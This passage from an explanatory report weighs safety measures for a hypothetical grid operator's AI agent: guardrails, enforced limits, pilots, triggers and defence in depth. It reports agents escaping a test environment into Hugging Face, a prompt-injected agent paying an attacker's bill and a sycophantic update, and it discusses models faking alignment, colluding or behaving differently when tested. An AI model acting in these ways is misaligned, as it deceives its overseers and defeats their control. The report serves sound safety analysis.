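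In general, the agent has to keep asking. Plaut and colleagues prove that if its questions become an ever smaller share of its decisions, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many regions, such that the right action in one region reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 regions and the agent has asked about 1,000 of them. In the rest it can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. In their construction, each wrong guess can carry an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Over a million decisions, the agent would make about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe would be about

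e^(−450,000/40,000) ≈ 0.000013

or roughly 1 in 77,000. Each individual guess would have looked quite safe.

They also give an algorithm that does much better under three assumptions. The mentor must almost always be safe, because the result only compares the agent with the mentor. An action that the mentor chose in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The mentor's decision rule must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent follows its best current guess at that rule and asks the mentor at random from time to time. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. Over a long enough period, both the agent's extra risk and the share of decisions on which it asks fall towards zero.

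That period may be very long. Suppose n numbers describe each situation. If one ignores constants and logarithms, the bound on the extra risk over T decisions shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of questions like T^(−1/(4n+2)). After a million decisions, these bounds are 1 per cent and 10 per cent if n is 1, and 52 per cent and 72 per cent if n is 10. Describing a supplier's email takes far more than ten numbers, though the agent may do better than its bounds.

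The method also needs a way to tell that a situation is new, and there are limits to how well any detector can learn this. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that learning to detect inputs unlike the training data is impossible in some settings, and gives conditions under which it is possible. Perfect detection is impossible if familiar and new cases can look the same, as when a saboteur sends the operator exactly the email that an honest contractor would send. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that learning can fail even when the two kinds of case never overlap. The detector learns only from familiar examples, so it has to draw a boundary without seeing any new cases.

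Novelty detectors can be useful despite these results, because a program can easily notice when demand is outside its recorded range. But the operator cannot treat the absence of an alarm as proof that conditions are familiar.

### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

An agent could instead act in unfamiliar conditions only if no plausible theory of the situation predicts much harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) develops such a guardrail. It keeps a list of theories about how the world works and updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. For each proposed action, it finds the highest chance of harm that any sufficiently plausible theory predicts, and it blocks the action if that chance exceeds a threshold.

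Suppose the operator sets the threshold at 1 per cent, and its guardrail has three theories about how a neighbouring grid will react to a command:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour compensates quickly | 90% | 0.1% |
| The neighbour compensates slowly | 8% | 0.5% |
| The neighbour disconnects | 2% | 30% |

The probability-weighted average chance of harm is about 0.7 per cent, so a guardrail that used this average would allow the command. The cautious guardrail would block it if the third theory counts as plausible.

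Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. They count a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the true theory is on the list with an initial probability of p, and α is less than δ × p. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the highest chance of harm under any plausible theory is never lower than the true chance. For example, if p is 20 per cent and the operator wants 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and α must be below 0.01. The third theory has 2 per cent of the combined probability, so it is plausible and the guardrail blocks the command.

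If the true theory had an initial probability of one in a million, α would have to be below 1 in 20 million. Almost every theory would then be plausible enough to count, so the guardrail might block nearly everything. If the true theory is missing from the list, this guarantee does not apply.

The researchers tested the guardrail on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that exploded if a payout was too high. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average.

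Even a guardrail that used the true probability of harm often failed to save the agent when it allowed actions with up to a 10 per cent risk. An agent that took a 10 per cent risk of death 25 times would die with a probability of 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93 per cent. The operator would therefore have to set the guardrail's threshold to limit the total risk over a year of commands, not just the risk of each command.

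In practice, the guardrail would probably need a neural network to estimate these probabilities. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to keep the agent from learning to exploit the network's mistakes. The guardrail would still enforce a limit, but its decisions about what to block would also be behaviour that nobody can fully predict.

### How enforced limits fail

The most ordinary failure is a limit that does not work as its designers intended. In 2026, OpenAI's test environment was supposed to isolate its agents but did not. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated untrusted data as trusted once a program had inserted it into a piece of fixed text. Such errors can stay hidden for a long time, because a broken limit looks the same as a working one until something tries to cross it. The operator should therefore test the limits, for example by using a purpose-built program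 to send forbidden commands, instead of waiting for the agent to try one.

Actions that a limit permits can also cause harm. The agent that paid the attacker's bill used its payment tool in an approved way. On the grid, every generator could stay within its own band while their combined output overloaded a line. A limit on line flows would prevent that, but the operator has to think of adding one. For email, it may be impossible to find a limit that stops harmful messages and lets useful ones through.

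Finally, some systems have no safe state to fall back on. The generator's backup works because holding the output steady is safe for the generator, but it may not be safe for the grid. If an ice storm brings down several lines, supply and demand can become unbalanced within seconds, and a controller that requests no change, or waits for an engineer to answer a question, will not prevent a blackout. The operator needs a backup that can respond well to the emergency, which is much harder to build and verify. The agent's correspondence is easier in this one respect, because the supplier can usually telephone if the agent stops writing.

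## Which conditions favour which approach

The grid operator must decide which of the four approaches suits each of its agent's three jobs. People faced similar choices earlier over nuclear power, pesticides and genetic engineering, and several writers drew general rules from them. Most of those rules work for some of the agent's jobs but not others.

### Keeping decisions correctable

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described a dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change how it develops, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, changing it is expensive and slow. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with his answers to it.

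His main answer was to prefer decisions that people can correct, which he called corrigible. He paid particular attention to a decision's *control cost*, the cost of putting it right if it proves mistaken. Where nobody can estimate that cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less when they abandon them. He also looked for decisions that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and it makes little difference to the final result. He was wary of technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy investment and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

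By these standards, a language model that runs on its developer's own servers is easy to correct, as OpenAI showed when it withdrew its sycophantic update. The data centres that run such models are much less flexible. A model can also become hard to withdraw because an organisation has come to depend on it. If the grid operator closes its correspondence department, the control cost of its agent rises sharply, even though the agent has not changed.

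Collingridge thought that competition and deference to experts make correction harder. Competing firms may all refine one design and stop looking at alternatives. Genus and Stirling give an example of deference from the 1930s, when the findings of one leading authority on lead determined a wrong limit for safe exposure. The same could happen with AI, because much of the expertise on a frontier model belongs to the company that sells it.

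His approach has an important limit: people can sometimes reverse a decision but not its effects. The operator can switch its agent off a second after it emails the network drawings to a stranger, but the stranger still has the drawings. The control cost is low, but the decision is still very sensitive to error. Collingridge also wanted people to avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps, and publishing a model's parameters is one of these.

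*Social Control of Technological Risks* separates the two halves of the dilemma by examining how much people can know about each technology and how much they can control it. Risks have been harder to manage when their causes are newly discovered, when they depend strongly on how people react to the technology, and when its capabilities are broad and poorly defined. General-purpose AI seems to have all three features, while a program that checks generator settings against fixed limits has none.

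### Anticipation and resilience

Collingridge wanted to make errors cheap to correct. The American political scientist Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), argued that a society needs to make errors in order to become safer. He compared two strategies. *Anticipation* means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. *Resilience* means coping with dangers as they appear and learning from them. He recommended anticipation in only one of four situations:

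| | People know what to do about it | People do not know what to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is predictable** | Anticipation | More resilience, less anticipation |
| **The danger is unpredictable** | More resilience, less anticipation | Resilience |

The review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) sets out the argument that preventing a danger people misunderstand can do more harm than good, and that it uses up money and gives up benefits that could have made people safer in other ways. Wildavsky complained that governments wanted "trial without error" and thought they should judge a technology by its net benefit.

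The table is useful for AI if it classifies dangers rather than the agent's behaviour. Nobody can predict what the grid agent will propose in an ice storm, but the operator's engineers can predict what happens if a generator changes its output too fast, and they know how to block the command. That danger therefore belongs in the top left. The dangers from the correspondence belong mostly in the bottom right, where Wildavsky would have the operator try things and recover from mistakes.

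He based his case for resilience partly on the "rule of sacrifice", his term for the idea that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and some fail. Short points out that backup parts help only if they fail independently. Suppose two neighbouring grid operators can cover for each other, and each operator's AI agent fails on 1 per cent of days. If the failures are independent, both agents fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If both operators use copies of the same model and the same kind of weather causes the failures, both agents may fail on one day in 100. Many organisations use the same few frontier models, so simultaneous failures are a serious problem for resilience in AI.

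The table also leaves out whether people can recover. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent harm on a large scale. Ten years earlier, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) had said that when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. This exception matters for the grid agent, because the network drawings are in the bottom right of the table and their loss is permanent.

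Short has a further objection to Wildavsky's historical argument that new things must do more good than harm, because societies became safer while adopting new hazards. Short points out that scientists discovered many of these "new" hazards in things people already used, and that health improved partly because governments monitored it, which is a form of anticipation. Short also objects that adding up benefits and harms ignores who receives them. For example, the grid operator would save money on its correspondence, but its customers would lose power in the blackout.

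### Cautious trial and error

*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988) examines why civilian technologies had not caused a catastrophe in the United States, despite close calls and long-standing warnings from critics. It covers how the country had dealt with toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, threats to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect.

Like Wildavsky, they think people cannot make good decisions about complex problems without learning from errors. But they give four reasons why ordinary trial and error works badly for the worst environmental risks:

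- A single trial can expose billions of people.
- Some damage is permanent or nearly so. Polluted groundwater can take centuries to recover.
- The evidence may come late. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer.
- There are too many possible problems to watch. American companies were using more than 60,000 chemicals.

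They found that regulators had adapted the method, though not consistently. Regulators tried to limit the damage a failure could do, sometimes assumed the worst when unsure, tested for harm instead of waiting for it, and set priorities. Genetic engineering is the most encouraging case. In the mid-1970s, people feared that it would produce new epidemics. After thousands of experiments with no known harm to health, the burden of proof shifted to those who considered the research too dangerous.

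The good record is not strong evidence that these strategies work. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that the country may have been lucky, or that some of the harm may not have appeared yet. Even if the five technologies count as independent, completed trials, the formula for a clean run of tests gives (1 − p)^5 = 0.05, so the record is consistent with a chance of catastrophe as high as 45 per cent per technology. Two of the five cases, ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect, were far from over in 1988. The record also excludes the 1984 leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed several thousand people.

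Limiting the damage is the strategy that carries over best to AI, because it works whatever the cause of the failure. Testing carries over less well because an AI agent, unlike a pesticide, may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Assuming the worst is also difficult, because a general-purpose agent with full access could do so much harm that an operator who assumed it would never use the agent. If the operator first removes the agent's access to the control network and the drawings, the worst case becomes much milder, and the operator can assume it and still use the agent for useful work.

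### Probes that are safe to fail

Managers use a framework called Cynefin (pronounced kuh-NEV-in, from a Welsh word) to match their way of deciding to the kind of problem they have. Snowden and Boone (2007), in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, sort problems by how causes relate to effects. The examples in the last column of this table are from the grid:

| Context | Cause and effect | Recommended sequence | Example |
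|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Clear to everyone | Sense, categorise, respond | A proposed voltage is above its limit |
| Complicated | Clear to experts after analysis | Sense, analyse, respond | A control program is slow to return commands |
| Complex | Clear only in retrospect | Probe, sense, respond | Suppliers learn that they are writing to an AI agent |
| Chaotic | Constantly shifting | Act, sense, respond | Several lines fail at once in an ice storm |

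Snowden and Boone compare a complicated problem to a Ferrari, which an expert mechanic can take apart and put back together, and a complex problem to a rainforest, where everything affects everything else and the whole keeps changing. They advise managers facing a complex problem to run small experiments, see what patterns appear and encourage the good ones. If managers can't tell which context they are in, Snowden and Boone suggest breaking the problem into parts and deciding which context each part belongs to. This is good advice for the operator, whose three jobs for the agent belong in different rows.

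Complexity is a reason to experiment, but the experiments have to be, in their words, "safe to fail". In a complex context, people understand causes only in retrospect, so they cannot establish that an experiment is safe by predicting how the system will behave. OpenAI seems to have believed that its cybersecurity test was safe to fail, but its agents broke into Hugging Face. Something other than a prediction has to make the experiment safe, such as an enforced limit or the absence of anything valuable within the agent's reach.

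Safety measures can also limit what operators learn. Snowden and Boone warn that managers who control a complex situation too tightly will prevent informative patterns from appearing. An agent that can only write to invented suppliers is safe to test, but the test shows less about how it would treat real ones. The operator has to limit the damage the agent can do while keeping the rest of the trial as realistic as possible. Their evidence for the framework is mainly stories from management, which are better evidence that managers find its distinctions helpful than that using them prevents disasters.

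### Why irreversibility gives waiting a value

None of these rules shows how to weigh a possible disaster against the benefits of using a system. A small calculation can help with that. Suppose the operator is considering an AI system for two periods. Full use earns 10 in each period, in units that might be millions of pounds. With a probability of 0.1 the system is dangerous, in which case full use causes a disaster that costs 200. If the operator starts full use now and continues for both periods, the expected value is

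2 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 0

An operator who had to decide now or never would be indifferent. But suppose that by the end of the first period, somebody else will have found out whether the system is dangerous, perhaps because another grid operator publishes an incident report. The operator can then wait, earn nothing in the first period, and use the system in the second only if it is safe:

0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

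Waiting is worth 9, although full use is worth nothing on average. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this effect in 1974, in work on whether to develop natural areas, and Claude Henry independently published a similar result that year. People who leave a valley alone can still develop it later, but those who develop it now cannot restore it if they learn that they should have kept it. Leaving it alone therefore has additional value, because people can use what they learn in the meantime. A calculation based only on today's averages omits this value.

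Waiting is valuable here because the damage is irreversible. Suppose instead that the operator would notice the danger after one period and could repair all the damage for 10. Full use now would then earn 10 in the first period, minus an expected 1 for repairs. The operator would continue in the second period only if the system was safe, which adds an expected 9. The total is 18, twice the value of waiting.

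Waiting also has to bring information to be worthwhile. If the operator learned nothing new by the second period, it would face the same gamble with only one period of benefits left, worth 10 − 20 = −10, so it would decline and would have gained nothing by waiting. Operators can learn about some dangers of AI from other people's incidents and research. But an operator can probably learn how an agent affects its own suppliers only by using the agent, and it then has to consider a pilot.

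### A pilot compared with narrow use

In the pilot, the operator runs the system at 5 per cent of full scale in the first period. If the pilot gives warning of danger, the operator stops. Otherwise, it moves to full use in the second period. Let d be the pilot's detection probability. The expected value has three parts:

1. The pilot earns 0.5. If the system is dangerous, the pilot does 5 per cent of the damage, which costs 10. The expected cost is therefore 1, and the first period is worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.
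2. With a probability of 0.9 the system is safe and earns 10 in the second period, which adds 9.
3. With a probability of 0.1 × (1 − d), the system is dangerous and the pilot gives no warning. Full use then earns 10 and costs 200, which adds −19 × (1 − d).

The total is

8.5 − 19 × (1 − d)

The alternative is *verified narrow use*, in which the operator restricts the system to a job for which its engineers can prove that the disaster cannot happen. Suppose this job earns 1.4 per period, or 2.8 in total.

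A pilot that always detects danger (d = 1) is worth 8.5. At d = 0.8 it is worth 4.7, at d = 0.7 it is worth the same as narrow use, and at d = 0.5 it is worth −1. The pilot is better than narrow use only if d exceeds 0.7. If d is below about 0.55, the pilot is worse than not using the system at all, because it mainly gives the operator false reassurance before a disaster.

An operator will find it hard to know whether a real pilot's detection probability, d, is above 0.7. When OpenAI judged its sycophantic update by users' approval, d was close to zero. The operator can roughly estimate d for its own pilot by planting known faults, as it would for a red team.

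The calculation also assumes that a pilot at 5 per cent of full scale does 5 per cent of the damage. This is reasonable for muddled delivery dates, since a twentieth of the emails will contain roughly a twentieth of the muddles. It is wrong for the network drawings, because a single email can do all the damage. If a failure in the pilot costs the full 200, the expected cost of the first period rises from 1 to 20 and the total becomes

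−10.5 − 19 × (1 − d)

This is negative for every value of d, because even a pilot that was certain to detect the danger would detect it by causing the disaster. Between these extremes, if d is 0.8, the pilot is better than narrow use as long as the loss from a failure in the pilot is less than 29, or about 15 per cent of the loss from the full disaster.

### When people cannot agree on the probability

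We have so far assumed a 0.1 chance that the system is dangerous, but nobody can look up such a figure for a real AI system. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly. They add that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often do not fit established risk management standards and may undermine them.

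Suppose the operator's advisers put the probability anywhere between 0.01 and 0.3, and agree that d is 0.8. One way to compare the options is by *regret*, the difference between what an option yields and what the best option would have yielded at the same probability. The table gives the expected values at both ends of the range, and the largest regret for each option:

| Option | Value if the probability is 0.01 | Value if the probability is 0.3 | Largest regret |
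|---|---|---|---|
| Full use now | 18 | −40 | 42.8 |
| Pilot, then full use | 9.9 | −6.9 | 9.7 |
| Verified narrow use | 2.8 | 2.8 | 15.2 |

For example, if the probability is 0.01, an operator that chose narrow use gets 2.8 but could have had 18, so its regret is 15.2. The largest regret always occurs at one end of the probability range, because each value changes linearly with the probability.

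An operator that wants to minimise its maximum regret should run the pilot, while one that wants the best worst case should choose narrow use, the only option that never has a negative expected value. Both rules avoid choosing a single probability, but the mathematics does not determine which rule to use. A company that could survive a loss might reasonably prefer to minimise regret, while a regulator responsible for people's electricity might prefer the best worst case.

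It may be more useful to find the probabilities of danger at which the best option changes. If p is the probability of danger, full use is worth 20 − 200p and the pilot is worth 10.5 − 58p. Full use is best if p is below about 6.7 per cent, the pilot is best between about 6.7 and 13.3 per cent, and narrow use is best above that. Advisers who could never agree on a figure for p might still agree that it is more than 13.3 per cent.

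This is the idea behind *robust decision making*, a method for choosing under deep uncertainty. People usually predict the future first and then choose the best plan for it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that under deep uncertainty this leads either to gridlock, because people cannot agree on the prediction, or to plans that fail when the prediction is wrong. Robust decision making reverses the order, roughly as follows:

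1. List the strategies to compare.
2. Describe hundreds of plausible futures, without having to agree how likely each one is.
3. Work out how each strategy performs in each future.
4. Look for the conditions under which each strategy fails badly.
5. Improve the strategies, decide which warning signs to watch for, and repeat.

In the example, if d falls below about 0.7, the pilot's largest regret exceeds that of narrow use, so both rules favour narrow use. The pilot fails badly when danger is likely and the reviewers are poor at spotting it. The operator has little control over how likely danger is, but it can try to make its reviewers better at spotting it, and it can decide in advance to stop the pilot if they miss too many planted faults.

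*Control in Crisis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that planners already use methods of this kind for climate change and infrastructure. Mengesha recommends robust decision making for frontier AI but does not apply it to an actual decision about a model, so how well it would work there is unknown. It may work less well than in water planning, where planners can build hundreds of futures by varying rainfall and demand. The worst surprises from AI may come from something nobody thought to vary, as emergent misalignment did, and a strategy that does well in every listed future could still fail when that happens.

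To address part of this problem, Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a library of scenarios, and that developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file what they would do in them. Developers' existing safety policies contain triggers for action, but most of these cover only one company and one type of hazard. By comparing the filed plans, the authority could find gaps in the response to the library's scenarios, such as two companies each expecting the other to act first. Some responses, such as cutting off a system's access, might also help in scenarios that nobody had foreseen. This is still only a proposal, and Mengesha expects companies to resist rules that limit how they can respond.

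### The case for precaution and the case from the cost of delay

People who favour precaution think that a serious threat can justify restrictions before anyone has proved that it is real. They argue that restricting a safe system loses some benefits until the operator learns that the system is safe, whereas releasing a dangerous one may cause harm that nobody can undo. Tests that find no problems are weak evidence of how a system will behave in new conditions. Withdrawing a system also becomes harder once people depend on it, as Collingridge warned. The people who would suffer most from a blackout have usually not agreed to the risk.

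Stirling (2016) argues that when critics call precaution unscientific, as they often do, this has more to do with the influence of powerful interests on regulation than with any flaw in precaution itself. He would keep calculations of risk where the conditions for them hold and use a broader, precautionary assessment elsewhere. On the grid, this would mean calculating the rate of wrong delivery dates but not claiming to calculate the chance of sabotage.

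The opposing case is that delay also causes harm. A tool that finds grid faults faster could prevent some blackouts each year. People easily overlook the harm of not having it, because nobody can prove that it would have stopped a particular blackout. The Mercatus Center, a pro-market research institute, argues in an issue paper that regulation burdens new technologies most, even when they would replace more dangerous old ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* says that regulators examine the risks of going too fast and largely ignore those of going too slowly. Both organisations campaign for lighter regulation and draw on experience with older technologies, but they are right that a calculation is incomplete if it leaves out the harm of the existing arrangement.

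The two-period example, with p at 0.1 and d at 0.8, can illustrate both cases. Suppose the system also prevents accidents, which raises its benefit from 10 to 15 a period. Full use now is then worth 10 and the pilot 9.6, so delay loses just enough benefit to justify skipping the pilot. Suppose instead that the benefit stays at 10 but the loss from a disaster is 300. The pilot's value falls to 2.2, below the 2.8 from narrow use, so precaution is the better choice. Raising one uncertain figure by half can therefore shift the choice from the pilot to either full use or narrow use. People who disagree about whether to release a system may agree about the method and differ only over such figures.

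The two sides disagree more deeply about harm with no upper limit, such as human extinction. If the harm is unlimited, any probability above zero outweighs every benefit, so no use of the system could be justified. Defenders of speed can reply that somebody can imagine an unlimited disaster from almost any technology, or from doing without it. Asking for a specific route by which the system could cause the harm partly resolves this, because if there is one, the two sides can discuss how to close it. The grid operator knows several routes from its agent to a blackout. For a much more capable system, people may be unable to list the routes, and then neither side has a good answer to the other.

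### The conditions side by side

These answers have enough in common to suggest five questions about any proposed use of an AI system:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can people specify safe behaviour exactly? | Prove it, or check every output against the specification | Test, use human judgement, and limit what the system can reach |
| Can they bound the environment? | Formal verification against a sound model | Limits that need no model, and monitoring for unfamiliar conditions |
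| Is the harm reversible? | Staged use, with corrections along the way | Isolated tests, enforced limits, narrow use, or waiting if information will arrive |
| Does the trial resemble real use? | Give weight to clean results when deciding whether to expand | Treat clean results as weak evidence and rely on limits |
| Does delay cost a lot? | Start early with whatever use is already safe enough | Wait for better tests and for other people's experience |

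The second question is often harder than it looks for general-purpose systems, since an environment may seem bounded only because nobody has examined it closely. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

The answers can also conflict, most importantly when the need is urgent but the harm could be irreversible. Urgent need is a good reason to start narrow use today, which brings some benefit immediately, but a poor reason to run a pilot in which a single failure could do all the damage. Full use could still be justified if the benefits were large enough, but decision-makers should compare the whole harm with the whole benefit and should not count on learning from a mistake.

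For the generator settings, the table favours checking every proposal and blocking any that fail. For the control software, it favours proof where the requirements are exact, and simulator tests with a backup for cases such as when sensors disagree.

The correspondence looks like the worst of the three, but the operator can split it. An agent without access to the drawings or other confidential files can still arrange deliveries, and a pilot suits that part of the work because most of the agent's mistakes will be reversible. Engineers can keep sending the drawings themselves.

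## The order of measures and how they combine

Most of the grid agent's work needs more than one kind of safety measure, and the operator can't put them all in place at once. A reasonable default order is:

1. Bound the harm. Install enforced limits, so that a failure cannot do damage that people are unable to repair.
2. Probe the agent inside those limits.
3. Prove whatever people can specify exactly.
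4. Widen the agent's use in stages.
5. Return to an earlier stage when the agent or its surroundings change.

### Testing the order

The two-period example shows the value of bounding the harm before probing. A pilot in which a single failure could cause the full loss of 200 was worth −14.3 at a detection probability of 0.8. If the operator first installs a limit that stops 95 per cent of such failures, the expected loss from failure during the pilot falls from 20 to 1, and the pilot is worth 4.7 with the same agent and reviewers. If the limit stops only 80 per cent, the pilot is worth 1.7, less than the 2.8 from verified narrow use. The pilot is the better choice only if the limit stops more than about 85 per cent, so the operator should test the limit before testing the agent.

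Most proofs come after probing because people seldom know at the start which properties matter. The engineers may not realise that two sensors can disagree until it happens in a simulation, and they cannot write a requirement for it before then. Probes can also reveal conditions that a proof's model leaves out, such as falling demand. The main exception is the proof that a limit works, which the operator needs before the probes begin.

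Engineers should prove what they can about a system before it is used more widely, so that they find any faults a proof could reveal before those faults cause an accident. Staff can then spend their time watching for problems that the proof does not cover.

A change does not destroy all the earlier evidence:

| Evidence | If the agent changes | If its surroundings change |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that an outside limit holds | Still valid | Valid only if the proof's model covers the new surroundings |
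| Clean trials of the agent | The count restarts at zero | They count only for conditions that still occur |

Another reason to start with limits is that a proved limit is one of the few things the operator can keep when a developer replaces the model.

The operator can close the agent's route into the control network before it has identified every way the agent might misbehave, because this requires only a list of things worth protecting. It can write that list in an afternoon, but it may never finish a list of possible misbehaviour. This order seems to conflict with established risk management, whose usual stages Ziosi and colleagues list as planning, identifying risks, analysing them, evaluating them and only then reducing them. It is hard to reduce a risk that nobody has identified, so the operator should still identify what it can on paper, install the obvious limits, and use the probes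 to find out more.

### When the order should differ

If people can already specify safe behaviour exactly, they should start with proof. The operator knows the limits for its generators, so before the agent proposes any settings, the operator can verify the program that will check them.

Some trials are dangerous even inside limits, particularly those that test whether a model can break out of its limits. Developers can test a less capable model first. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards and the model's behaviour in smaller runs. This helps only if the results also apply to more capable models, and they may not. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code had a much larger effect on GPT-4.1 than on the older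 GPT-4o.

An emergency may also change the order. If the existing fault-finding system is failing and blackouts are likely, the operator might start using an agent for one narrow task before fully probing it. The operator should still install the limits first, because cutting off access usually takes less time than probing.

If limits are so tight that a probe reveals little, the operator has to loosen them, preferably one at a time, so that the engineers know which loosened limit to examine if the agent's behaviour changes.

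For a system far more capable than people, there may be no limit that anyone can trust and no smaller version that behaves similarly. The order of measures then has no safe starting point, and the remaining option is to withhold the system.

### Decisions made in advance

Moving forward or back through a series of measures works better if people decide beforehand what will trigger each move. An *adaptive pathway* is a plan for a series of decisions, with the signals that will trigger each one. For example, a town might build a flood wall on foundations that can carry a higher one, and agree to raise the wall when the sea reaches a stated level. The town doesn't have to predict how fast the sea will rise, as long as it measures the level and raises the wall as agreed.

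The trigger must come early enough for the response to take effect. Suppose the operator's reviewers can check 2,000 of the agent's emails a week, the number of emails grows by 100 a week, and training another reviewer takes eight weeks. The operator should start training one when the number reaches

2,000 − 8 × 100 = 1,200

If growth doubles to 200 a week, the trigger has to fall to 400. A trigger based on last year's pace can therefore go off much too late. This is a concern for AI developers. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

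Triggers can be too sensitive as well as too slow. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm accumulate. Suppose the operator accepts errors in 1 per cent of the agent's emails, and reviewers check a random 500 each month. They should find about five errors. The table compares two possible triggers for restricting the agent:

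| Restrict the agent if reviewers find | False alarms at a 1% error rate | Chance of acting within a month if the rate triples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more errors | 38% of months | More than 99% |
| 10 or more errors | 3% of months | 93% |

Staff would soon learn to ignore the trigger of six. The trigger of ten raises a false alarm about once in three years and still catches most large changes quickly. Neither trigger would be enough for an irreversible harm, because the operator has to act before the first error.

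Someone also has to keep measuring the indicators for a trigger. Mengesha expects live indicators to become periodic check-ins unless organisations keep paying for them. He suggests that companies could post bonds, which they would lose if a declared trigger occurred and they did not act. More simply, the grid operator could give one named engineer the power to suspend the agent without asking the manager whose budget depends on it.

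### Why a second measure adds less than it seems

Developers often combine several measures in the hope that one will catch what another misses, an approach called *defence in depth*. Suppose that two measures each miss 10 per cent of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss the same failure

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

or 1 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that half of each measure's misses have a shared cause, such as a style of wording that neither recognises. This cause is present in 5 per cent of failures, and both measures then miss. In the other 95 per cent, each measure must miss at a rate u that brings its total to 10 per cent:

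0.05 + 0.95 × u = 0.10

so u is about 0.053. The chance that both miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × u² ≈ 0.053

or about 5.3 per cent, more than five times as high as the independent figure. Adding more measures with the same weakness hardly helps:

| Number of measures | All miss, if independent | All miss, if half of each one's misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

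If the operator instead adds a cruder third measure, which misses 30 per cent of failures but for unrelated reasons, the share of failures that every measure misses falls from 5.3 to 1.6 per cent. Adding a mediocre measure of a different kind can therefore catch more of the remaining failures than adding a good one of the same kind.

The operator can look for shared causes of failure by planting 100 faults and recording which ones each measure misses. If two measures each miss about ten, and their misses are independent, they should have about one miss in common. Four or more shared misses would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. This test can find only causes that the planted faults represent.

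Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far the leading techniques for alignment share their weaknesses. They presented the work at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. They considered seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

- Developers are unwilling to pay for it, in money or lost performance.
- AI abilities become extremely high or jump suddenly.
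- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Something produces emergent misalignment.
- Checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Models generalise from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

They then judged which of these conditions would defeat each of seven techniques:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it | Unclear |
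|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate the model's responses | 5 | 0 |
| Learning from AI feedback | Another model rates them by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person judges | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 | 0 |
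| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker models, then trains a stronger one on the results | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and answers questions but does not pursue goals | 1 | 2 |

The top three are the easiest to add to current training, and they share almost all their weaknesses. A developer that uses all three may therefore get little more protection than from using one. Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because only one of the seven conditions would make both fail. But that condition is dangerous generalisation, which is the main worry in new situations. In the table, it makes every technique fail except Scientist AI, which developers may reject as too costly.

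These are the paper's judgements, not measurements, and it describes the analysis as exploratory. Its text and table sometimes disagree. For example, the text says deception and collusion could affect iterated amplification, while the table counts it as safe from both. The conclusion about the top three is more secure, because those techniques all adjust the same kind of network with similar feedback.

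Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring, safety tests and outside controls. An enforced limit can fail because of a programming error or a forgotten connection, neither of which has much to do with how the agent generalises, so it combines well with trained restraint. Their failures aren't completely independent, though, because an agent that generalises badly may also look for the forgotten connection.

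### Joining the evidence in a safety case

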